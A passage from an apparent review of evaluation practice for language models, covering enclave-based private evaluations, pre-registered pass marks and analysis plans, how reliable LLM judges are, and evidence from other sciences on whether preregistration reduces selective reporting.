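Trask and colleagues disclose several ways the pilot fell short of this design. Gemini depends on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders cannot build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

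In theory, the method is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. The arrangement was still safer than sending the prompts to Google's ordinary servers, where they could end up in training data by accident. In the pilot, someone would probably have had to defeat the protections on purpose.

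Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. They put the extra computation at under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

The method does little to prevent selective reporting. The paper cites the 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena to show why benchmarks need protection, but a company could send 27 variants through an enclave and publish only the best score. The evaluator would know the number because it has to approve every run. Readers would learn it only if the evaluator were free to publish the count, and the seven steps include no duty to publish.

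The attestation could, however, be useful when combined with a registration. A team could put the software's expected hash in its plan, and the enclave's signed statement would later show that the planned software had run, which a time-stamp alone can't do.

The name is somewhat misleading. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the treatment, so their hopes can't influence the outcome. In the pilot, however, AVERI's staff knew they were grading a Google model's outputs. "Mutual secrecy", a phrase Trask and colleagues also use, is more accurate.

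The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides, according to its authors. OpenMined had already tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but on public material: the old GPT-2 model and a small sample of a biology dataset. The pilot's authors call their model "frontier-class", which overstates the standing of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, since Google had published scores for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March.

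### PRML

A small startup focuses on a narrower question, whether an evaluator chose the pass mark before seeing the score. Its product, PRML, is a file format and set of free tools for recording the pass mark in advance. The developer describes it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects. Before a run, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a standard text file. The software hashes the file, and an independent authority time-stamps the hash. The evaluator can also add the hash to Rekor, a public log. After the run, anyone can check the receipt offline, and the checking program returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

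PRML standardises the hashes and time-stamps that Panossian used, so that a program can check the receipt and researchers don't have to invent their own procedure. The developer has written versions in four programming languages, which produce identical files, and adapters for several evaluation tools. One adapter is for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, and the institute lists that adapter in its catalogue of extensions.

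The developer acknowledges that a receipt proves only that the evaluator fixed the pass mark first. As with other registrations, a team could still file several, say with pass marks of 75%, 80% and 85%, and later show the highest one that its model reached. A public registry would expose this only if every file had to appear in it. PRML also has no standard way yet to link the file to evidence from the run. The developer calls this the main remaining technical gap and has budgeted $13,000 of a $30,000 six-month plan to close it.

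Adoption was close to zero when the developer last updated the appeal on 29 August 2026. The project had received no outside funding and had no paying customers, though two conversations about paid pilots were open.

The best objection came from a firm that assesses AI systems for clients. The firm told the developer that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing begins. That may be enough for a client who trusts the firm and has seen the plan, though it does not help an outsider who sees only the final report. The objection still suggests that fewer people need PRML than the developer had hoped.

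The developer also set a deadline for the project and then made it easier to meet. Originally, the developer would stop expanding PRML unless a larger evaluation tool adopted it by 1 December 2026. The deadline is now 1 February 2027, and a paid contract or an organisation that requires PRML receipts also counts. The developer posted the change as a correction that still states the old terms, and said an internal record already contained the new ones. Readers can't verify that claim.

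### What official bodies ask for

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed programme for testing AI applications, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds, which is close to what PRML records. There is no penalty for not doing so. PRML's developer read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and reports on Manifund that a reader could work out the decision rule in only three, and that only one stated a numerical threshold. The developer has a product to promote, but also published the verdict on each case study, so others can check the count.

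The same appeal cites a second count, from *Evaluation Cards*, the collection of benchmark results discussed earlier. Its template has a field for preregistration, which was filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks (reported as 0.0%). An empty field may only mean that nobody looked for a registration or entered it, and the count covers benchmarks, not every evaluation that uses them. Still, it shows that adding the field was not enough to get people to fill it in.

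NIST has also begun to recommend the idea, in draft guidance that evaluators don't have to follow. The developer reports that the January draft, on automated benchmark tests, compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

NIST's own practice better shows how a public plan can work. On 21 May 2024, it issued a 20-page plan for the pilot of ARIA, a programme that assesses the risks of AI applications (NIST, 2024). In the plan, NIST described the tests in the future tense and warned that the pilot would involve far fewer test runs and participants than the first full evaluation. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues later reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. The tests included red teaming, in which people try to make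 an application misbehave.

Readers can compare the plan with the report, much as they could with a registration. The plan has no independent time-stamp, but an agency would find it hard to backdate a document it had issued publicly before the tests. NIST designed the scenarios, so the companies could not choose the tests on which their products did best, though they could choose whether to enter.

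## What publishing a judge's code settles and what it leaves open

LLM judges have become a standard way to score free-text answers. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) examined 3,334 papers on language generation from four NLP conferences. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge, but 46% of those from 2025 did, while 43% used human raters. Only about a third of the 2025 papers with a judge compared its grades with human ones. To check how well the judge graded in the rest, readers need its code and outputs.

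### How a judge turns an answer into a score

An evaluator starts with a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain or avoid. The judge's prompt usually combines the rubric with the question, the answer to grade and sometimes a reference answer. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) sorts judges by what they produce. In direct scoring, the judge gives a single answer a number or a verdict such as "correct". In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Evaluators can also have the judge reason in writing first or rate several qualities separately, and they can combine verdicts from several judges.

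The number of judgments in pairwise comparison grows quickly as models are added. With eight models, direct scoring takes eight grades per question, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. The order of the two answers can also change the verdict, so a careful evaluator judges each pair in both orders and needs a rule for pairs where the winner changes.

A parser then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, but this sometimes fails. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, two judges graded the same 21,600 answers. GPT-5.5 returned no readable verdict for 108 of them (0.5%), and Claude Opus 4.7 returned none for 979 (4.5%). As with refusals, the evaluator needs a rule for answers left without a grade.

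The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score. Suppose the tax-law team from the earlier example asks models A and B 100 questions each, and the judge returns these verdicts:

- A: 62 correct, 8 partly correct, 28 wrong, 2 unreadable
- B: 57 correct, 20 partly correct, 11 wrong, 12 unreadable

| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Partly correct earns nothing, unreadable counts as wrong | 62.0% | 57.0% |
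| Partly correct earns half a point, unreadable counts as wrong | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Partly correct earns nothing, unreadable is dropped | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Partly correct earns half a point, unreadable is dropped | 67.3% | 76.1% |

A wins by five points under one rule and B wins by almost nine under another, even though the answers and verdicts are the same. The team could defend any of the four rules.

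Some judging pipelines chain several decisions into one grade. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of the small decisions can be right while the way they combine is wrong, so it checks the final labels against human raters. Errors also add up, so if a grade depends on three independent decisions that are each right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time.

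The choice of which answers to send to the judge can bias a score. Some evaluators first mark answers with a strict rule, such as an exact match, and send only the failures to a judge. The judge can then raise a score but never lower it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit that began this way, on questions about Indian financial regulation. A second judge later graded every answer, which made it possible to estimate how often a judge would reject answers that the strict rule had accepted.

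### What evaluators release

Shared evaluation software came before most LLM judges. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built the Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021, after its researchers often struggled to reproduce published scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software packages each benchmark with its data, prompt, metric and rules for processing the output. Each package has a version number that goes up whenever a change affects the scores. The software can also log every answer.

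Biderman and colleagues don't consider a prompt printed in a paper a substitute for code. Such prompts are often wrong or hard to match to the code, because researchers tidy them up for human readers.

The UK AI Security Institute has since made its own framework, Inspect, public, and some benchmarks now come with a judge. OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of health advice, together with the physicians' grading criteria and the grading code, so anyone can repeat the grading. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.57 to 0.71 and 0.57 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Publishing the code does not settle what counts as good advice when physicians disagree.

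*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to the wording of their instructions, has one of the fullest releases. The release includes all twenty instruction templates and 31,194 records of judge calls, each with its settings and the model name the provider returned. A separate scoring program lets outsiders test a new judge without paying for access to the original ones.

A preregistered study can release much less. For *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a language model extracted claims from the audited sources in two separate passes. The release includes the raw results of each pass and a record of how the author settled every disagreement. It doesn't include the model's name, prompts or settings, because nobody logged them at the time. Companies also keep some evaluation software private, as Google did with its internal harness for SWE-Bench Pro.

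No one seems to have counted how many papers release their judge's prompt and code. The nearest figure comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts, a task similar to judging. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure something. Only four explained how the researchers turned the model's reply into a label or number. Teams also handled refusals differently. One discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another kept asking until the model gave a number. Readers can't judge the effect of such choices if the paper doesn't report them.

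### What a rerun can uncover

Biderman and colleagues used the Harness to show how much two ordinary ways of running a benchmark can differ. In ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark, an evaluator can show the model only the question and check which answer text it assigns the highest probability, or list the options and check which letter it picks. Switching between the two requires changing two lines in a settings file.

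Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer texts and 72.4% with letters, while the larger Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% and 81.3%. If one report had used letters for Mistral and another had used answer texts for Mixtral, the weaker model would have appeared almost 16 points ahead. Falcon-7B's score instead fell from 40.2% with answer texts to 25.9% with letters, about what guessing would give.

The rerun also helped clarify an ARC result that Mixtral's developers had published without describing their set-up. Biderman and colleagues could not reproduce the result with answer texts, but the letter method gave scores consistent with it. They could work this out because the benchmark code was shared and anyone could download the model. An outsider did something similar for OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified.

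Saved outputs also allow this kind of check on measurements more complicated than the simple scoring programs in these examples. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the rules and conditions from a prompt, then audited the ranking without rerunning any model. Some prompts had been measured in more than one round. Two equally reasonable rules for merging the rounds gave different results for four of the eight models and moved the headline figure by seven percentage points.

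Sarkar also found that the documentation counted a result as stable if it stayed within a tolerance relative to the average, but the code applied a fixed tolerance of 0.05. The documented rule classed 80 of 98 cases as stable, while the code's rule classed 50. A reader with only the paper could not have noticed this mismatch. Because Sarkar was checking their own work, the case shows that an outsider could find such a mismatch with the same files, but it doesn't show that outsiders usually look.

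### When the judge changes or disappears

A judge can be rerun only while its model is still available. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's study went out of service within ten weeks of the measurements. A ninth had returned no usable results, probably because of a time limit in Sarkar's own software, but the provider retired it before Sarkar could confirm this. Biderman and colleagues estimate that OpenAI made at least hundreds of studies irreproducible when it withdrew one model, code-davinci-002, in January 2024. Researchers also rarely check whether a judge stays the same while it is available. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, and none had tested the judge's stability over time.

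In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, a preregistered study from September 2026, Haoyuan Zhu and Jie Zhang wanted to find out whether a model can tell from a half-finished solution whether the final answer will be right. Their plans required the judge to pass several stability tests first. After 52,988 attempted requests in two campaigns, it had not passed them.

In the first campaign, the judge read four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems and gave the probability that each solution would reach the right answer. Zhu and Zhang sent about a tenth of the requests twice, with the temperature set to 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next token. The median change in probability was 0.007, within the permitted 0.03. But when Zhu and Zhang used the probabilities to rank the four solutions to each problem, the order often changed. The median correlation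 between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 means an identical order, and the plan required 0.90.

In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was almost nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two probabilities was typically about 0.0000000003, so a tiny fluctuation could swap two solutions. More data would not have helped much. In a simulation of an alternative design with up to 748,000 calls, the judge failed the test in all 500 attempts.

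In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, waited at least a day, and sent exactly the same requests again. Every request succeeded, and the information they recorded about the model did not change. The judge repeated its full ranking in 78 of the 100 cases, fewer than the 99 the plan required. It kept the same top choice in 95 cases and the same order for 98.6% of the pairs of solutions. Without a registered measure, a team could have reported only the 98.6% and called the judge stable.

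Follow-up tests, also preregistered, ruled out some simple remedies:

- **Waiting for a better day.** The judge repeated its full ranking in 80.5% of cases within a day and 80.0% across days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%.
- **Changing provider.** Models from four providers repeated their rankings within a day in 74% to 88% of cases.
- **Checking the provider's version code.** OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day, and rankings with the same code agreed no better than rankings with different codes. DeepSeek's code never changed, but its rankings did.
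- **Running the judge privately.** An open model on a dedicated server repeated 98.7% of its readable rankings while the server was quiet, but only 89.3% when it was handling other requests.

The judge's instability probably arises because providers process many customers' requests together. The size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its calculations, and a small rounding difference can change a close decision. Heavy traffic made the judge less stable even on the private server, which ran software meant to prevent this effect. Zhu and Zhang caution that this result doesn't prove batching caused the instability at the four providers.

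These figures are probably worse than most evaluators would see. Ranking ten similar solutions exactly is very demanding, and a judge that only has to tell clearly right answers from clearly wrong ones should be more stable. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems produced the near-ties in the first campaign. They had preregistered both thresholds without first measuring how stable a judge could be, and they say a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither was reachable.

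Repeated grading can reduce the problem. In a simulation based on their data, Zhu and Zhang combined five rankings into one for each request, and two such combined rankings matched exactly 98% of the time. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) proposes judging a replication by whether it recovers the same distribution of results, not the same output. If twenty runs of the tax-law judge had put model A between 61% and 63%, an outsider who got 62.5% would have replicated the result, but one who got 55% would not.

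Timoneda and Vallejo Vera stress that a judge that gives stable results can still be consistently wrong. In three datasets, they found that how they measured something with a language model could reverse the sign of an effect in the later statistical analysis.

Open models offer some protection against withdrawal, because researchers can keep a copy of the weights. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends including an open model as a baseline and publishing prompts and logs. If the original judge is withdrawn, outsiders can still use the logs to recalculate the scores or try another judge on the same answers, but they can't use them to find out what the original judge would have done with a different prompt.

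### Tuning a model to a public judge

A developer can run a public judge privately as often as it likes and adjust its model until the grades go up. Some researchers train models on a judge's grades, as in three of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. The model then learns whatever the judge rewards, which can include the judge's mistakes. If the same judge also does the final grading, the score partly measures how well the model has adapted to that judge.

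*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) cites *Cheating automatic LLM benchmarks: Null models achieve high win rates*. A null model gives the same reply to every question, so if one achieves a high win rate, the judge rewarded something other than a good answer.

Benchmark designers can test for design flaws before they publish. The *JudgeSense* release includes simple tricks that would beat a flawed task, with the scores they achieve. Keeping the judge secret would make it harder to tune to, but outsiders could no longer check it for errors. A compromise would be to publish a hash of the judge's code before the test and the code itself afterwards, then write a new judge for the next round.

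### Whether open code makes preregistration unnecessary

Vaccaro argues that published code doesn't reveal a hidden search, and that few readers have the time or money to repeat the search themselves. This is a reply to the argument that machine learning already has the right safeguard because researchers publish their code and AI experiments are cheap enough for anyone who doubts a result to rerun them.

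The strongest argument for publishing a judge's code is that it helps others find errors. A registered plan can contain a faulty parser, as Kurtulush's study of written reasoning showed, and registration doesn't fix it. Someone who reads the code alongside a sample of graded answers has a good chance of noticing the fault.

Vaccaro's point about cost is also weaker for regrading than for rerunning a whole experiment. Zhu and Zhang paid about 0.30 yuan, or roughly four US cents, to repeat their 100 judge requests. At that price, a reader could try fifty judge prompts on 100 saved answers for about two dollars. But the reader needs the team to release those answers, which isn't always straightforward. Zhu and Zhang offer the providers' raw replies only on request, subject to a review of the providers' terms of service.

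Vaccaro is right that published code omits the choices a team made before settling on it. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested whether models can find serious errors in papers. The researchers planned to use three judges but dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet after it found few errors as a reviewer, and then required the remaining two to agree. The change seems reasonable and they disclosed it, but the final code alone would not show that a third judge had been planned.

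Such a change can greatly affect how many errors are confirmed. Suppose each judge independently recognises a correctly identified error 80% of the time. Two judges who must agree will confirm it 64% of the time, while a majority of three would confirm it about 90% of the time. A reader might think to test a third judge, but would not know that the team had planned to use one and had seen some of its results.

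Preregistration also requires a reader to compare the plan with the paper. But this takes about an hour and doesn't require access to the models, so readers can still do it when the judge is no longer available.

Publishing a judge's code and preregistering an evaluation differ most when a team dislikes its result and publishes nothing. Nobody then has code to rerun, but a public registration would at least show that the team had planned the evaluation.

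## Whether registering a plan reduces selective reporting

Most people who recommend registration expect it to make researchers report their results less selectively, as well as leave a trace of unpublished evaluations. For language models, the direct evidence is little more than one experiment with a registration protocol and one small study of researchers using a template. Researchers in other sciences have compared registered and unregistered studies for years, with mixed results.

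### Whether cheap experiments make registration pointless

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) used GPT-3 in place of human subjects in four economics experiments, for about $50 in total. The objection mentioned earlier, that registration adds little when experiments are so cheap, comes from this paper. Horton argued that a registry works partly because an ordinary study has a fixed cost, and preferred "push button" code that anyone could copy, rerun and try with different wording.

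Vaccaro argues that the low cost of trying many configurations makes registration more necessary because it makes a hidden search easier. But it also makes registration harder to enforce, since a team can try many configurations in secret and then register the best one. Readers have to trust what the team discloses about its pilot runs.

In a later version of Horton's paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning take the hidden search more seriously. They warn that researchers could try many prompts and report only the favourable results, and they recommend publishing all the code and showing the results under many variations of the prompt. Researchers can't fully control the wording of some variations, such as those a program produces by translating the prompt into another language and back. This makes it harder to find one lucky phrasing and present it as typical. But researchers still decide which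 variations to run and which to report, an objection that Thomas and colleagues make to robustness checks in general.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way around the enforcement problem. Researchers can't secretly try out their analysis on a model that nobody has released, so the confirmatory test should use one. The protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher experiments freely on current models and settles on a configuration.
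2. The researcher registers the configuration, the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The rule for eligible models needs care. If it said only "the next good model", a researcher could skip a release that gave an unwelcome answer. Thomas and colleagues want a rule precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. It could name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Their template adapts the AsPredicted form. Like Vaccaro's, it covers the prompt, the settings and the handling of invalid answers, and it also asks the researcher to specify:

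- whether the model gets the items one at a time or in batches
- a formula for the outcome
- the share of invalid answers above which the researcher gives up on a model and moves to the next
- what to do if a company withdraws a model family or launches a new one

The guarantee is weaker for people who can use a model before its release, such as the developer's staff and early testers. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and later show only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

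The wait for the next eligible model is usually short. Someone registering on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5.

### The test on data with no effect

To see whether the protocol blocks false findings, Thomas and colleagues set up two tasks in which any finding had to be false.

In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews of machine learning papers as written by a human or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews is assumed to be zero. A hypothetical researcher wants to claim that AI is writing peer reviews, so a configuration counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI.

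In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one person, and picked the day with fewer calories. The imaginary researcher claims that an intervention between the two days made people eat less. There was no intervention, and Day 2 had fewer calories in 50% of the 9,161 pairs in the full dataset and 49% of the 100 in the sample. A configuration counted as a hack if the model chose Day 2 at least 53% of the time.

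The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations changed only the sampling settings or put ten items in one request. Others tried to influence the model's answers, for example by describing Day 2 as a follow-up day on which healthier substitutions might appear.

Let H(m, c) equal 1 if configuration c is a hack on model m, and 0 if it is not. Let next(m, c) be the next released model that gives valid answers with that configuration. Then

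mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}.

The share of hacks that stop working on the next model was 17 of 23 (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, from 53.5% to 87.5% for the reviews and from 58.2% to 83.7% for the diaries.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, when 14 of the 20 models were already out. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven configurations had been hacks on GPT 5.4, the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The 95% interval for six out of seven is about 49% to 97%, so this result adds little precision.

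GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, because it had come out shortly before the registration. Adding it affects the confirmatory analysis, since all seven hacks come from that model, although Thomas and colleagues say it does not. The addition did not make the result look better. If they had started from GPT 5.3, the latest model before GPT 5.4, all five of GPT 5.3's hacks would have failed on Grok 4.20.

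### How much of the result is luck

A threshold of 53% is easy to reach by luck. If a model answered the 100 diary questions by tossing a coin, it would have about a 31% chance of choosing Day 2 at least 53 times. A second round would then miss the threshold 69% of the time, which is close to the reported mitigation rate of 72.7%, even though there would be no real hack to mitigate.

The models were presumably more accurate than coin tosses, but random mistakes have a similar effect. A model that judges each pair correctly 80% of the time and favours neither day would choose Day 2 about 49.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and would reach 53 about 22% of the time. In the experiment, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24%) reached 53.

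The published results also contain an accidental control. Two of the configurations use the same prompt at temperature 0 and differ only in top-p, a setting that stops the model from drawing unlikely fragments of text. At temperature 0 the model is supposed to pick the likeliest fragment anyway, so top-p should make no difference. One configuration is therefore practically a rerun of the other on the same model, and the same is true of two of the batched configurations. Counting through the results gives this comparison:

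| | Diaries | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Hack on one model, and again on the next | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| No hack on one model, but a hack on the next | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |
| Hack on one model, and again in the near-identical run on that model | 10 of 15 (67%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

In the diary task, configurations that were hacks on one model were hardly more likely to be hacks on the next model than configurations that were not. Chance can therefore explain nearly all the non-transfer in this task. The preregistered test showed the same pattern on a small scale, where one of the six diary configurations that were hacks on GPT 5.4 was also a hack on Grok 4.20, compared with two of the five that were not hacks on GPT 5.4.

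The review task gives better evidence that real hacks can fail to transfer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reviews in batches of ten, it labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI, compared with none when it read them one at a time. The increase appeared in all three batched configurations, so it was probably not a fluke. The next model to give valid answers labelled no reviews as AI in any of those configurations.

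Most hacks persisted in near-identical reruns on the same model, which suggests that changing the model does matter. But a third of the diary hacks disappeared even on the same model. These counts are small and noisy. The plain diary prompt carried over to the next model in none of five cases, while a near-identical prompt did in five of seven.

Thomas and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the mitigation rate stayed high unless the threshold was very low. Luck alone would produce the same pattern. Coin tosses reach 51% about 46% of the time, 53% about 31% of the time and 56% about 14% of the time, so the share of lucky results that fail to repeat rises with the threshold, from 54% to 69% to 86%. The team calculated that a diary result is statistically significant at the 5% level only if it is 59% or higher. Two of the 184 results were that high, and coin tosses would have produced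 about eight. The diary task therefore gave the protocol very few publishable false findings to block.

The other stress tests modeled a cunning researcher who registered either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that had most often been a hack so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more under both strategies. It was at least 50% when the analysis was limited to one company's models at a time, but some of those groups were very small.

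A protocol that rejected every finding would have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues also checked whether theirs confirms true effects. They resampled the diaries so that Day 2 really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model confirmed these effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. They do not report the same comparison on data with no effect, which would have shown directly how much the change of model contributes.

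The data support a simpler argument for the protocol. A researcher free to choose among the 11 configurations after seeing the results could have found a diary hack on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers. A researcher who had to keep the hack picked on one model would have succeeded on the next about 27% of the time. Most of that drop comes from having to commit to one configuration, so ordinary preregistration would achieve it too, provided the researcher had not already seen the results. Readers have much better grounds to believe that when the model is unreleased.

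This experiment measures what happens to a fixed set of configurations under the protocol. Nobody in it was trying to publish a paper, so it does not show whether researchers who adopted the protocol would behave differently. The tasks of Baumann and colleagues, in which a model's labels often reversed a result, would be a harder test. A prompt that strongly pushes every model towards one answer may well hold up better under a change of model than one that succeeded by luck.

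### Watching researchers use a template

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) adapted preregistration to machine learning projects in which researchers train a model on some data and measure its accuracy on a held-out test set. They studied how people behaved, but with only six participants.

Their example of why a plan is needed is predicting how popular social media posts will be. A researcher who predicts whether each post will be shared at least ten times can get close to 100% accuracy, because almost no posts are. If the researcher instead predicts the number of shares for each post, the model explains about 35% of the variation. Both are reasonable ways to test how well popularity can be predicted, and someone who tries both may publish only the more impressive result.

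The template has two parts. Before training, the researcher registers the question, the outcome, the data, the metrics and the models to compare against. After training, but before opening the test set, the researcher registers the finished model, states whether anyone has already used the test data and lists any changes to the first part. This lets researchers improve the model during training.

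Hofman and colleagues gave six PhD students 90 minutes to predict depression among teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. The students received the data in advance with the outcomes shuffled, so they could explore the variables without learning how the predictors related to the outcomes.

Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others had to be reminded to choose their variables before training. The researchers think several would have tried both versions and kept the better one without preregistration. Another student registered one way of filling in missing values and later decided a different one was better, but kept to the plan.

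At the end, the researchers asked what the students would do if accuracy on the test set came out lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three said they would go back to the test data, such as by changing settings and measuring again, which would make the final score misleadingly high unless they disclosed it. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the registration, even though they had just used the template and heard it explained.

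This study of how people use a form had no comparison group. The researchers were in the session reminding students to commit, which a website would not do, and the answers about the test set were hypothetical. Still, half of a group of trained researchers did not see why a second look at the test data was a problem, which suggests that a form without some teaching would have a limited effect.

### What other sciences have found

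Registration spread in medicine and psychology before anyone had much evidence that it worked. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys wrote on Andrew Gelman's blog (2014) that there was a good argument for registration but no evidence. He planned to check whether published results changed after medical journals began to require registration in 2005. He and his colleagues registered their own plan first because there were many equally good ways to do the analysis.

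Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. The later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, so the investigators had to name the main outcome in advance. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later success rate might have been much closer to the earlier one.

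Registration was not the only thing that changed between the two periods compared. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left less for a new drug to add. But better care does not easily explain the result about other outcomes, which suggests that researchers had been making the kind of choice that registration restricts.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt a finding. Among the 30 that tested something new, the figure was 50%, so replications explain only a little of the gap.

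A success rate of 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists test, because even a study of a true effect often misses it by chance. Ordinary articles must therefore leave out many null results, which explains at least part of the gap between them and registered reports. But researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier questions, where they expect a null result and want the journal's promise to publish it.

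Preregistration without that promise has a weaker record of reducing selective reporting. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking tends to leave too many results just past the threshold for significance, and in the main analysis this excess did not differ meaningfully between registered and unregistered trials. But registered trials with a complete analysis plan showed less p-hacking. A registration in economics can be little more than a notice that a trial exists, which leaves the researcher free to choose the analysis later.

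Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs.

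Both sides of the debate cite van den Akker and colleagues' comparison of 193 pairs of studies. Vaccaro lists it among the evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but it doesn't support that claim. Conway (2026), in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, recalls citing it as evidence that preregistration did not improve scientific reporting, and wondering whether the movement should be "fired". That conclusion is too strong, because the preregistered studies had larger samples. After reading what advocates sent in reply, Conway now accepts that preregistration can do a small but useful job.

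The larger samples also make the missing difference harder to interpret, because a larger study is more likely to detect an effect that exists. If preregistration removed some false positives while the larger samples added true ones, the share of positive results could stay the same. Journals can still reject a preregistered study because its result is dull, so the published ones are a selected group. Registered reports mostly avoid this problem, which may be why Scheel and colleagues found a large gap and van den Akker and colleagues found none.

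The newest comparison, a 2026 preprint called *Preregistration Works*, scored papers on animal experiments by how fully they reported ten basic items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 22 preregistered papers averaged 0.794, compared with 0.637 for 13 other papers by the same authors and 0.593 for 20 papers from the same journals.

The preprint's reviewers objected to its title. Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, point out that the teams who volunteered to preregister may already have been more open, and that some journals enforce the reporting guideline more strictly than others. Comparing papers by the same authors helps with the first problem, but those authors' habits may have improved over time. The score also doesn't measure selective reporting, because a paper can describe its methods in full and still leave out failed experiments.

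### Who chooses to register

In most of these comparisons, researchers chose whether to register, and those who registered were a minority. *How effective is AI for evaluating open science practices?* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates that the share of preregistered studies rose from about 3% in 2014–2017 to about 13% in 2022.

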